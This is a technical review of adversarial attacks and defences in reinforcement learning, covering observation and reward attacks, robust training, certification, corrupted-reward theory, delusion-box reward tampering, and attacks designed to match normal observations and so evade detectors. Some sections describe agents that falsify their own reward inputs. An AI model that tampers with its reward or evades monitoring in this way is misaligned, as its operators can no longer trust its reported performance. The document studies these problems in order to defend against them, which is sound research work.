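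The experiment used the video game Pong, in which two players bat a ball back and forth and score when the other misses. The victims were eight DQN agents trained to win. The attacker received no reward for winning. It received a reward of one point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's side, whether or not the opponent was there to return it.

Tretschk and colleagues attacked the agent with a second neural network, which took in the game's image and produced a small change to add to it. They joined this network to the front of the victim's and trained the pair as a single agent to maximise the attacker's reward. They kept the victim's weights fixed, so only the attacking network changed. It could learn, for example, that a false image now would bring the paddle to a useful place several moves later.

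The limit applied to the whole image rather than to each pixel. It was $10^{-4}$ in the paper's units, or about 1.7% of the brightness range per pixel if the change was spread evenly. Changes of this size were visible but would not have hindered a human player.

Each agent then played 40,000 frames from each of five random starts. Without an attack, the victims earned around 100 of the attacker's points by the end, because some of their shots happened to go down the middle. Under attack, they earned about as many as agents trained from scratch for the attacker's reward. The victims' networks were unchanged and still chose the action they rated highest for the image they received.

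Tretschk and colleagues compared their main method with a simpler attack, which used a separate agent to choose the action the attacker wanted at each moment, then computed an image change to force that action. Against the five victim agents they had trained, the simpler attack forced the chosen action 86% to 95% of the time and did about as well as the main method. Against three longer-trained agents from OpenAI, it succeeded only 49% to 61% of the time and earned far fewer of the attacker's points, while the main method still worked.

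This older experiment covered one simple game, and the attacker needed the victim's weights and the original training environment. Its lasting contribution is to treat the attack as a learning problem with its own long-term reward.

### Choosing the best attack is a decision process too

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* that, against any fixed policy, the attacker's problem is itself a Markov decision process, and that an optimal policy for this process is an optimal attack.

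If the attacker can alter only observations, the process is easy to write down. Its state is the true state $s_t$, and its action is the choice of a false observation $\tilde{s}_t$ from $B(s_t)$. For an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible, the reward and the next state are

$$r^{\text{attack}}_t = -R\bigl(s_t, \pi(\tilde{s}_t)\bigr), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P\bigl(\cdot \mid s_t, \pi(\tilde{s}_t)\bigr)$$

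The victim's policy $\pi$ is now part of the attacker's environment. An attacker with a different aim only has to change the reward, for example to 1 when the victim takes the action a target policy would take and 0 otherwise.

McMahan and colleagues also cover attackers who can alter the state, the action and the reward as well as the observation. They divide each time step into four moments, one for each signal, and let the attacker act at each. The attacker collects its reward only at the fourth moment, and its discount factor is $\gamma^{1/4}$ per moment, which matches the victim's discount factor of $\gamma$ per time step.

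The attacker can therefore use all the standard methods of reinforcement learning. An attacker that knows the environment and the policy can compute the best attack by planning. One that knows neither can learn it by trial and error, if it can observe the true states and interfere repeatedly. The effort grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the policy. Freezing the policy makes the attack easier to learn, because the attacker's environment then stays the same between attempts. Tretschk and colleagues noted that their attacker would have to retrain if the victim changed.

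The defender's problem is harder because the defender cannot see the true state and has to reason about what it might be. McMahan and colleagues show that when observation attacks are possible, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Without observation attacks, the defender can efficiently compute the best defence that depends only on the current situation.

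Learned attackers often fall short of the optimum, so an agent may survive one only because the attacker is poor. Venkatesh and colleagues trained three attackers against the same ordinary decision rule on their grid, and the average scores they produced had a standard deviation of 158 points. On CartPole, the attacker never ended an episode while training against four of five defended agents. The pole stayed up so long that the attacker received no useful signal to learn from.

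### What robust training preserves and what it costs

The most direct defence is to train the policy against the strongest attacker within the limit, to maximise its worst-case return. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, measured how much performance this sacrifices on four simulated walking and running robots. They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation and tested them under six attacks, including random noise and two learned attackers. Each cell below gives the average return with true observations, followed by the return under the most damaging attack.

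| Robot and limit | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | Softer attacker in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, $\epsilon = 0.075$ | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah, $\epsilon = 0.15$ | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant, $\epsilon = 0.15$ | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

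Robots given ordinary training performed well normally, but their performance collapsed under attack. On Ant, random noise of the same size as the attack barely affected the return, which was 5,329. Worst-case training prevented the collapse but reduced normal performance by 32% to 72%, a loss an operator would bear every day even if attacks were rare.

Li, Lv and colleagues argue that the trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness comes largely from the training process. If the permitted false observations never change which action is best, the ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust one. Training by small improvements may still fail to reach it, because a very strong attacker lowers the return of many intermediate policies and the agent settles for a cautious policy with a low return. In a toy problem with two states, about a third of starting policies got stuck this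 way.

Their remedy, shown in the last column, is to mix some ordinary training with training against a softer attacker, which tries to change the policy's output as much as possible rather than minimise its return. Without an attack, the resulting agents performed within 7% of ordinarily trained ones or better. Under the worst of the six attacks, they kept 36% of their normal return on Hopper and between 56% and 66% on the other three. That is a large improvement, but a robot that loses a third to two thirds of its return may well be falling. The results also varied a good deal between episodes, and a stronger attack could do more damage than these six.

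In another defence, the agent keeps a list of the true states that fit its recent observations and actions, and picks the action whose worst outcome across the list is best. Venkatesh and colleagues found that most of the protection comes from this cautious choice at the time of action, and less from cautious training. On the continuous grid with $\epsilon = 0.25$, the defence kept the score between 1.3 and 2.0 under the matched attacks that drove the ordinary agent's score to about −20. Without an attack, the defended agent scored 3.67, compared with 4.08 for the ordinary agent.

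On the 25-cell grid, however, the same caution made the agent perform badly even with no attacker present. It averaged −687 points, and about 70% of its episodes ran to the limit of 1,000 moves. A possible error of one cell is large on such a small map, so the agent could seldom rule out that it was next to the bomb. It had learned values good enough to reach the gold in a typical episode, but the cautious rule kept it from using them.

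Filtering the observations takes less work, since the policy needs no retraining. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, compared 192 combinations of agent, attack and filter at attack-size limits from 0 to 0.05. In the most damaging case without a filter, a moon-landing agent kept 59% of its normal return, averaged over the limits. Replacing each observation with the average of the last three raised this to 75%. Other filters did more harm than the attacks. Another agent on the same task kept 79% with no filter, but rounding the measurements to a coarse scale lowered this to 55%. A detector that replaced suspicious readings with the last trusted one pushed the return well below zero. Attacks had almost no effect on a simulated driving task, but all three attack methods use only the current observation, so this is weak evidence that the agents would withstand an attacker who plans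 ahead.

### What a certified bound guarantees

Certification aims to prove a minimum return for a policy against every attack within a limit, whereas testing covers only the attacks someone has tried. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews several certification methods and extends one.

Their method adds random noise to every observation before the policy receives it. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, the noisy readings look much the same with and without the attack, so the policy's behaviour cannot change much either. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a total change of at most $\epsilon$, no event can become more or less likely by more than

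$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take a policy whose return always lies between 0 and 100 and averages 90 with the noise added. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives 0.38, so the average return under attack is at least 90 − 38 = 52. Doubling $\epsilon$ to 0.1 lowers the guaranteed minimum to about 22. At 0.2 this simple calculation guarantees nothing.

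The guarantee applies only to the policy with noise added, which may perform worse than the original. It holds with 99% confidence because the calculation relies on sampled episodes. It also assumes a limit on the attacker's combined changes over the whole episode, whereas the tests above limit the changes at each step separately. An attacker who shifts one measurement by 0.05 at each of 200 steps uses a total of 0.7 by the usual Euclidean measure, or 10 if the changes are added up. Li, Panda and Xiang assume that the attacker makes the entire permitted change to the first observation, reasoning that an early error affects everything that follows. The guarantee sets a minimum only for the average return, so an occasional episode can still end in disaster.

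Certifying a risk-averse score, which penalises variable returns, gives more weight to bad outcomes. Training the policy to be moderately risk-averse usually raised the certified bound, especially for larger attacks. In a machine-maintenance task, the risk-averse policy repaired the machine when it was less worn, so a small misreading was less likely to change its decision. Too much risk aversion lowered the bound again because the policy repaired too early.

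### Agents with a model and a memory

The evidence so far suggests that model-based agents are also vulnerable to false observations, even though they predict what should happen next and so might be expected to resist better. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents of the Dreamer family, which compress camera images into an internal state, update that state from one image to the next, and learn by simulating how events will unfold. With true images, the agents succeeded in at least 97% of attempts at ten robot-arm tasks and scored between 859 and 943 out of 1,000 on ten other control tasks. Attacks designed with full knowledge of the networks reduced performance far more than random noise did on both sets of tasks.

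An attacker can also target the agent's internal state, because the agent carries it forward after the false image has gone. To measure the effect, Zhang, Tan and colleagues varied the timing of the attacks on four of the control tasks. The figures below are scores for the agent that held up best overall, under an attack that makes its situation look worse than it is. Each score is a share of the maximum, averaged over pixel limits from 0 to 0.12.

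| Frames attacked | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|
| Every frame | 44% |
| First half of the episode | 68% |
| Second half of the episode | 74% |
| Every second frame | 68% |
| Every fourth frame | 89% |
| Every sixth frame | 94% |
| Every frame, with random noise only | 91% |

Deliberately altering one frame in four did about as much harm as adding random noise to every frame. The agent performed much better when every fourth frame was altered than when every second frame was, which suggests that three true images in a row are enough to correct most of the false internal state.

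Attacks on the first half of the episode did more harm than attacks on the second half. Zhang, Tan and colleagues think this is because early errors stay in the agent's memory. That is plausible, but an early attack also leaves the simulated body in a worse position at the halfway point, and an agent that has lost its balance has to regain it regardless of what it remembers. Scores for whole episodes cannot separate the two effects.

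Filtering the images helped only partly, and it helped less when the attacker accounted for the filter. Keeping the network secret doesn't give full protection either. On one reaching task, image changes designed for one Dreamer agent left the other three with less than a quarter of the maximum score, averaged over limits on the changes of up to 0.16.

### When true observations return

A frozen policy with no memory bases each action on the current observation alone, so the first true reading restores its normal behaviour and policy recovery takes a single step. A short memory delays recovery only slightly. The Pong agents acted on the four most recent processed images, so four true ones cleared the attack from their input. A Dreamer agent may need longer, but it can also correct its internal state from true images without retraining.

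When true readings return, the physical system is still where the attack left it. In the tower example, the policy then brings the level from 64 back to 52 in three steps, but it cannot undo the spill if the tower overflowed at 62. In other cases the agent may have no safe way back. Schott and colleagues point out that an agent under attack can end up trapped in a poor region of its environment. Even where an escape exists, the policy may not find it, because an attacker can push the system into states that the agent rarely or never met in training, and a frozen policy cannot learn from its failed attempts to get out.

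## Why the agent's own data may not reveal the deception

A fall in reward is the usual sign that a learned policy has gone wrong, but it may never happen if the reward is false. When the agent wrecked its machine for a false reward of 1, its score rose, and each further training step gave it more evidence for the same choice. A frozen policy no longer learns from reward, but its operators often judge it by the same score, so they may not notice the deception either.

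### Two explanations for the same history

Suppose an agent chooses "continue" in the Damaged state and receives a reward of 1. A damaged machine might really be worth 1 per step, or it might be worth nothing and a faulty or hijacked sensor adds the 1. Both explanations predict the same reward every time, so even a million repetitions would not help the agent distinguish them.

Exploration can separate two models of an environment only if they predict different observations somewhere. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) makes this precise for a broad class of environments, treating the reward as part of what the agent observes. If two models differ only in the observed reward, the agent's data can separate them exactly when its behaviour reaches the point where they differ. No such point exists when the models differ only in the true reward and agree on every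 observed one, so the agent's data cannot separate them.

### The corrupt-reward decision process

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, turned this problem into a formal model. They start from an ordinary Markov decision process in which each state $s$ has a true reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1. They then add a corruption function $f_s$ for each state, which converts the true reward into the observed one:

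$$\tilde{R}(s) = f_s\bigl(R(s)\bigr)$$

In an uncorrupted state, $f_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In a state where the sensor is stuck at its maximum, $f_s$ maps every true reward to 1. The agent observes its state correctly, and only the reward it observes may be false. Its regret is calculated from true reward.

The model covers corruption from any source, including bugs and badly chosen reward functions as well as attacks. In one of the paper's examples, a real agent trained on a boat-racing game kept circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets because this scored more than winning the race. In another, an imaginary house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

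Standard learning methods can cope with random reward errors that average out to zero, because the average over enough samples approaches the true mean. In a fooled environment, the error can be the same on every visit, so more samples only make the estimate of the false reward more precise.

Everitt and colleagues showed the effect with Q-learning on a grid of 25 tiles. Most tiles gave a reward of 0.1, a goal tile gave 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. After a million steps, averaged over 100 runs, the agent's observed reward was 0.92 per step and its true reward was 0.009. The agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Adding three more goal tiles made almost no difference.

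### Why no policy is safe in every possible world

The paper's "no free lunch" theorem shows that no algorithm, however clever, can do better without assuming something about the corruption. A policy's worst-case regret is the most true reward it could lose in any world that might be the real one. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

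The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. The mirror world has the same states and transitions, but its true rewards are reversed and its corruption function undoes the reversal:

$$R'(s) = 1 - R(s), \qquad f'_s(x) = f_s(1 - x)$$

The observed reward in the mirror world is then

$$f'_s\bigl(R'(s)\bigr) = f_s\bigl(1 - (1 - R(s))\bigr) = f_s\bigl(R(s)\bigr)$$

which is the observed reward in the original world. The agent receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.

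Suppose that behaviour earns an expected true total of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original world. Each step worth $R$ there is worth $1 - R$ in the mirror world, so the same behaviour earns $t - G$ in the mirror world. Let $M$ be the highest total that any policy could earn in the original world and $m$ the lowest. The highest possible total in the mirror world is then $t - m$, and the agent's regret in the two worlds is

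$$\text{original: } M - G, \qquad \text{mirror: } (t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$$

These add up to $M - m$ whatever the agent does, so at least one is $(M - m)/2$ or more. No policy's regret can exceed the largest value of $M - m$ across all worlds. Applying the argument to the world with that value gives the theorem.

Suppose the house robot has 100 steps, and it observes a reward of 0.9 per step for baking cakes and 1 per step for standing in the shower. In one possible world, the shower reading is false and showering is worth 0. In another, showering really is worth 1, but baking is worth only 0.1.

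| Plan for 100 steps | Observed total | True total if the shower reading is false | True total in the mirror world | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shower | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Always bake | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Half and half | 95 | 45 | 55 | 45 |

Splitting the time evenly halves the worst-case loss, and no plan does better. Watching its rewards along the way doesn't help the robot, because they are identical in the two worlds.

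Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because an observed reward that could have been corrupted in any way carries no information about the true reward. The theorem also covers worlds that most people would dismiss, such as one in which a house robot's real purpose is to stand in the shower. It is useful in practice because it means that anyone who proposes a defence must state the assumption the defence depends on.

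### Why Bayesian agents can still fail

A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each possible world and updates these probabilities as data arrives. It can treat the observed reward as evidence about the true reward instead of maximising it. Everitt and colleagues tested whether this solves the problem under assumptions that favour the agent: only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high-reward states are common.

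Even so, such an agent can lose almost all the available reward. For example, suppose there are 100 states with observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and at most two of the states are corrupt. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that looks best given its starting probabilities, say the one with an observed reward of 1. But that state's true reward could be 0.01, and the state with an observed reward of 0.01 could have a true reward of 1. Only those two states would be corrupt and the observations would be the same, so the agent would make the same choice and lose 0.99 in reward per step for ever.

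A more suspicious agent might avoid the state showing 1 and choose another showing 0.95, but the same swap works against that state. This is a worst case, and an agent that rightly expects little corruption will do well in most worlds. The worst case matters more against an attacker, because the attacker chooses which states to corrupt.

### Limits on the amount of corruption

One way to use a limit on the number of corrupt states is to stop aiming for the very highest reward. The agent instead picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, a method known as *quantilisation*. If $q$ of $N$ states are corrupt and the environment is as favourable as in the Bayesian example, a well-chosen threshold keeps the average regret per step to at most

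$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/N}\right)^2$$

With one corrupt state in a thousand, this is about 0.06.

The method needs good states to outnumber corrupt ones by a wide margin. On the 25-tile grid with four goal tiles, the agent that used the threshold from the formula earned a true reward of 0.77 per step. With one goal tile it earned 0.05, although an even choice between the goal and the corrupt tile should give about 0.45. Everitt and colleagues also describe a version for tasks where the agent cannot stay in a good state, but they say this version needs too much data and computation to be practical.

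Other researchers assume a limit on how often corruption happens instead of where. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), each reward has a fixed, independent probability of being replaced by one the attacker chooses. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) allows false next states as well. If the attacker's share is small, most samples for each state and action are genuine, and the agent can give less weight to the outliers. A false reward that arrives on every visit to a state breaks this assumption, because the agent has no genuine samples from that state to compare it with.

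Random scoring errors can do little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses training in which automatic tests score groups of responses and, with probability $p$, an error reverses all the scores in a group. In the simplest case, the average update is $1 - 2p$ times its normal size. If 30% of groups are reversed, the average update is still in the right direction, at 40% of its normal size. According to the paper, this result depends on its particular rule for the errors and does not hold for faulty scoring in general.

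### Knowing what the attacker wants

An agent can also exploit what it knows about the attacker. Banihashem and colleagues designed a defence against the minimal-change attacker described earlier, who gives the target policy a lead of at least $m$ over every rival. This attacker has no reason to push a rival down further than necessary, so a rival that trails by exactly $m$ is suspicious, while one that trails by more was probably bad to begin with.

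The agent can calculate these leads from the poisoned rewards. It cannot tell how far the attacker pushed each suspicious rival down, but it knows that each one must do at least as well relative to the target policy under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst-case score over all the reward functions that fit this constraint. A standard linear optimisation finds that policy efficiently, and the policy's true score is guaranteed to be at least as high as its score on the poisoned rewards.

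On the four-state chain described earlier, the target policy's true score was −0.42 and the best possible was 0.34. The defence scored 0.03, a large improvement for an agent that never saw a true reward. But the agent had the complete table of poisoned rewards and knew the transition probabilities, and few real agents have all this information. The defence was also less effective when random noise was added after the attack, because the suspicious rival policies no longer trailed the target policy by exactly the same amount.

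The defence also needs an upper limit on $m$. If the agent sets the limit too low, it finds no suspicious rival policies and adopts the attacker's target policy. If the limit is too high and nobody attacked, the agent may treat unaltered rewards as poisoned and abandon the best policy. The agent cannot tell from the rewards alone which situation it is in. An attacker who knows about the defence can choose a larger $m$, although this takes more effort.

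### Independent reports

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If the reward it observes there is inflated, it gets no data that would reveal the error. Everitt and colleagues therefore studied "decoupled" reinforcement learning, in which agents can also learn about a state's reward from elsewhere. For example, the house robot might ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

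Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary agent visits both and observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. Now suppose each state also provides a report on the other, and the reports from both states give 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Any other true rewards would require both states to be corrupt, so the agent can be certain that the rewards are 0 and 1.

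The agent can learn a state's true reward if it receives a report of that reward from at least one state known to be uncorrupted, such as the laboratory where its designers test it. Otherwise, it needs reports from more than $2q$ states when up to $q$ are corrupt. With two corrupt states, for example, five reports are enough because at least three must be correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides only one report of each state's reward, so it meets neither condition unless every state is known to be uncorrupted.

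This works only if the reports fail separately. A broken sensor in the shower, for example, does not affect what the robot hears in the kitchen. But an attacker who controls the link that carries all the reports can falsify them all consistently, and the no-free-lunch argument applies again. Collecting the reports may also take a long time. The theorem guarantees that the expected time is finite, but its proof relies on random wandering, and the resulting upper bound grows exponentially with the time needed to travel between distant states.

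### Do language models use a verified record?

Independent evidence only helps an agent that draws the right conclusion from it. Nik Khah (2026) tested this on language models in September 2026, in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*. In the game, one of two options gives 1 point and the other gives 0, and a source reports the result of each round. The reports are accurate for four rounds and then may reverse, either because the two options have swapped values or because the source has begun to report the opposite of every result. The histories in these two cases are identical, character for character.

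Nik Khah then added one verified record showing the actual result of a single round beside the source's report of it. The models had been told that a source never stops reversing its reports once it starts, so this record settles the question. The test also included games where nothing changed and games where the payouts swapped and the reports reversed at the same time. These two cases also look identical, because the two changes cancel out.

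Each model received 64 games in four wordings, or 256 prompts for each situation. It had to answer with a single letter and could not write out any reasoning. The table shows how often each model judged the source correctly.

| What happened after round four | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 84% | 62% | 74% |
| Payouts swapped, reports accurate | 76% | 42% | 52% |
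| Payouts unchanged, reports reversed | 93% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Payouts swapped, reports reversed | 94% | 100% | 99.6% |

The models were very good at recognising false reports and much worse at recognising accurate ones. The most reliable evidence for this is the 72B model's score of 62% on games where nothing had changed. It wrongly judged the source inaccurate in the other 38%, though it scored 100% on the same games when the prompt stated the answer. Nik Khah discounts the other low scores for the two larger models because those models failed checks he had set in advance. Irrelevant details also affected the results. The Qwen models did worse when the record was for round six instead of round five, and Llama's accuracy depended on which letter stood for "accurate".

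The models often chose wrongly even when their diagnosis was correct. In a separate prompt, they had to choose between two new options that the same source had reported on. When the reports were reversed, the right choice was the option that the source reported as losing. On histories where they had correctly identified the reversal, the Qwen models chose that option only 12% to 20% of the time, and Llama 37% to 44%.

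All three are older models, well behind the best of late 2026, and a model that can reason before it answers might do better. The results still suggest that designers should test a verification step on uncorrupted channels as well as corrupted ones. If an agent mistook an accurate reward signal for a corrupted one and reversed it, the agent would corrupt its own rewards.

### When the agent can falsify its own inputs

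In the cases discussed so far, the agent would do better by its designers' standards if it discovered the corruption. But an agent that maximises observed reward has no reason to avoid a false reward, even if it perfectly understands where the reward comes from.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) illustrates this problem with an imaginary device called a "delusion box". Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which the agent can program to change what it observes. A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can set the reward to the maximum of 1 forever.

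Their argument compares two expected values. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box being real, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar{r} + (1-p)$, on the generous assumption that the agent would earn the full reward of 1 if there were no box. The agent therefore prefers the box once

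$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

If honest work gives a reward of 0.5 per step, the agent switches by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If the reward is 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion for an agent rewarded for reaching a goal and for one rewarded for predicting its observations. The exception was an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment, which would not use the box consistently because it learns nothing from false inputs. These are informal arguments about idealised agents that no computer could run. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a similar result for an optimal agent that can rewire its reward, but the proof depends largely on the assumption that the rewired reward is higher than any genuine one. The grid experiment shows that simple agents can behave in much the same way. The Q-learning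 agent had no concept of a sensor, but it still settled on the corrupt tile because that tile showed the highest reward.

The proposed remedies change what the agent maximises. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) suggests scoring outcomes in the agent's learned model of the world instead of in its raw observations. A faked observation then does not count as success if the model correctly represents it as fake. Hibbard supports this with two worked examples, not a general proof. The designers must specify in advance which things in the world matter, so this approach needs prior knowledge too.

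*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses a version of this idea in which the reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the state. This design removes the incentive to tamper with the inputs only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. In uncertain environments, the observations must also sometimes reveal real progress on the task, which an outside attacker who controls every observation can prevent.

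### Detecting false observations

When a frozen policy is under an observation attack, the evidence is different, because the false readings may not look like normal ones. Detecting the attack is then a hypothesis test of whether a history of observations and actions more probably came from normal operation or from an attack. The detector can raise a false alarm or miss an attack, and a stricter threshold makes one of these errors less likely but the other more likely.

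How well any detector can do depends on how much the two kinds of history differ. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_h P(h) \log \frac{P(h)}{Q(h)}$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability of history $h$ in normal operation and $Q(h)$ its probability under attack. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In that case no detector can beat guessing, and one that raises a false alarm in 3% of normal episodes will also flag just 3% of attacked ones.

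An attacker can reach that limit even when most of its reports are false. In a toy example from the paper, each episode starts in state A one time in three and in state B two times in three, and the agent needs to know which. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the agent's expected return from 1 to 0. But A then appears in two-thirds of the reports, so anyone who counts them will eventually notice. Suppose the attacker instead always misreports A but misreports B only half the time. A then appears in one-third of the reports, as normal, although two-thirds of all reports are false. The agent's expected return is then 1/6.

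Franzmeyer and colleagues used four simulated control tasks to test a detector that learned what normal episodes look like and added up signs of abnormality over time. They set its threshold to give false alarms in 3% of normal episodes, then compared a strong earlier attack with one designed to keep the observations close to their normal distribution. Each cell below gives the agent's return, followed by the share of episodes that the detector flagged.

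| Task | No attack | Earlier attack | Distribution-matching attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 / 3% | 9 / 100% | 11 / 4% |
| Pendulum | −189 / 3% | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 4% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3% | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% |
| Hopper | 958 / 3% | −762 / 96% | −261 / 2% |

The detector caught nearly every episode of the earlier attack but almost none of the other attack. The less detectable attack did less damage on all four tasks, though the difference on CartPole was tiny. Every agent still performed far worse than normal.

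These attacks only approximated the normal distribution, so a better detector might catch them. On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3% of normal episodes but none of the attacked ones, which suggests that the attacked observations looked unusually normal and that a test for this could work. Franzmeyer and colleagues also built attacks that matched the normal distribution exactly, by exploiting symmetries in each task. The detector flagged about 3% of those episodes, as the theory predicts.

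People did no better in a small study. Ten graduate students watched a video of each of two systems working normally, then watched 42 short clips and marked any in which the system seemed different. They marked 81% and 83% of the clips with two kinds of earlier attack, but only 32% of those with distribution-matching attacks. They also marked 34% of the normal clips, so they often gave false alarms. Ten people are too few to rule out a small difference between those last two rates, and an operator with years of experience of one plant might notice more than students watching clips of 10 or 100 frames.

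The theoretical limit applies only to tests that use the agent's own observations and actions. The agents in these experiments received no reward signal during the attack, and the attacker controlled everything they saw. A separate pressure gauge that the attacker could not reach would show a mismatch however plausible the false readings were. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the hardware that carries the observations as well as improving detectors. A detector that adds up evidence over many steps may also raise the alarm too late for a safe response.

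## How false experience persists in learned values and stored data

A frozen policy without memory responds correctly to the first true reading after an attack, because the attack changed nothing inside it. But an agent that was learning during the attack still has false values in its table or network, and often false experience in its replay memory. It has to unlearn these from true data.

The best-known experiments on "recovery" measure how an agent regains its score by learning to cope with an attack that never stops, not how it returns to normal after an attack ends. Old true data slow the agent's adaptation during an attack, whereas old false data slow its return to normal afterwards.

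### How long one false value lasts

In the earlier machine example, the agent learned from a false reward of 1 for "continue" that staying in the Damaged state was worth 10. Suppose it has rarely tried "repair" and estimates its value at 1, although the true value is 9. The false signal now stops, and "continue" gives its true reward of 0.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the Q-learning update as a weighted average of the old value and the target. Let $Q$ be the value of "continue". The machine stays in Damaged and "continue" still looks like the best action there, so the target is $0 + \gamma Q$, and

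$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q + \alpha\,(0 + \gamma Q) = \bigl[1 - \alpha(1-\gamma)\bigr]\,Q$$

Each true reward removes only a fraction $\alpha(1-\gamma)$ of the false value, because bootstrapping puts most of the old error back into the target. After $n$ updates the value is $[1-\alpha(1-\gamma)]^n$ times what it was, so the number needed to bring it down to a tenth is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln\bigl[1 - \alpha(1-\gamma)\bigr]}$$

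rounded up. With a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.1$, this gives:

| Discount $\gamma$ | Share of the false value removed per update | Updates to fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bootstrapping) | 10% | 22 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 45 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 230 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 2,302 |

The machine example uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so the agent leaves the machine broken for 230 more steps before the value of "continue" drops below 1 and "repair" looks better. At one step every five minutes, that is about 19 hours. The observed reward is correctly zero the whole time, so an operator could notice the problem long before the agent's behaviour changes. With a discount of 0.99, recovery would take longer than the table suggests, because the same false reward would have built up a value of 100 instead of 10, and bringing that down to 1 takes 4,603 updates.

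This calculation assumes that the agent never tries "repair" through exploration. Trying it once at the start would raise its estimate to about 1.8 and shorten the wait to about 170 updates.

Unlearning can take much longer than the attack itself. Suppose both actions start at a value of 1 and the attacker supplies only 20 false rewards. These rewards raise the value of "continue" to 2.6, and the agent then needs 97 true rewards of 0 to bring it back to 1. At these low values, a false reward adds nearly 0.1, while a true one removes 1% of the current value. Prolonging an already very long attack does little extra harm, since the false value levels off at 10.

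The agent also cannot correct some of its errors while the machine stays broken. During the attack it learned a value of 10.5 for running the machine hard in the Normal state, because that led to Damaged. Q-learning updates only the entry for the action just taken, so this value stays at 10.5 until the agent returns to Normal. When the agent finally repairs the machine, it runs the machine hard and breaks it again. That one mistake lowers the value of running hard to about 9.8, and from then on the agent runs the machine gently.

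A constant learning rate is the favourable case. Designers often lower the rate as training goes on, so that the estimates settle down. If the rate is $1/t$ at the $t$-th update of an entry, and the first $N$ of those updates used the false reward, the value falls to a tenth only once the total number of updates reaches about

$$N \times 10^{\,1/(1-\gamma)}$$

That is $100N$ at $\gamma = 0.5$ and ten billion times $N$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent also learns the false value more slowly under this schedule, but in practice it would never unlearn it. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved more generally that with a rate of $1/t$, the time Q-learning needs to converge grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, and they gave a simple example where this is unavoidable. If the rate falls more slowly, as $1/t^{\omega}$ with $\omega$ between ½ and 1, the growth is only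 polynomial. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, showed that with a suitable constant rate, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows no faster than about the fifth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$. None of these results concerns attacks, but an agent with false values is in the same position as one that started from a bad guess, and if its learning rate has decayed, it has to correct that guess in tiny steps.

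Freezing the policy right after an attack makes the false values permanent, because the agent can no longer unlearn them.

### False steps in the replay memory

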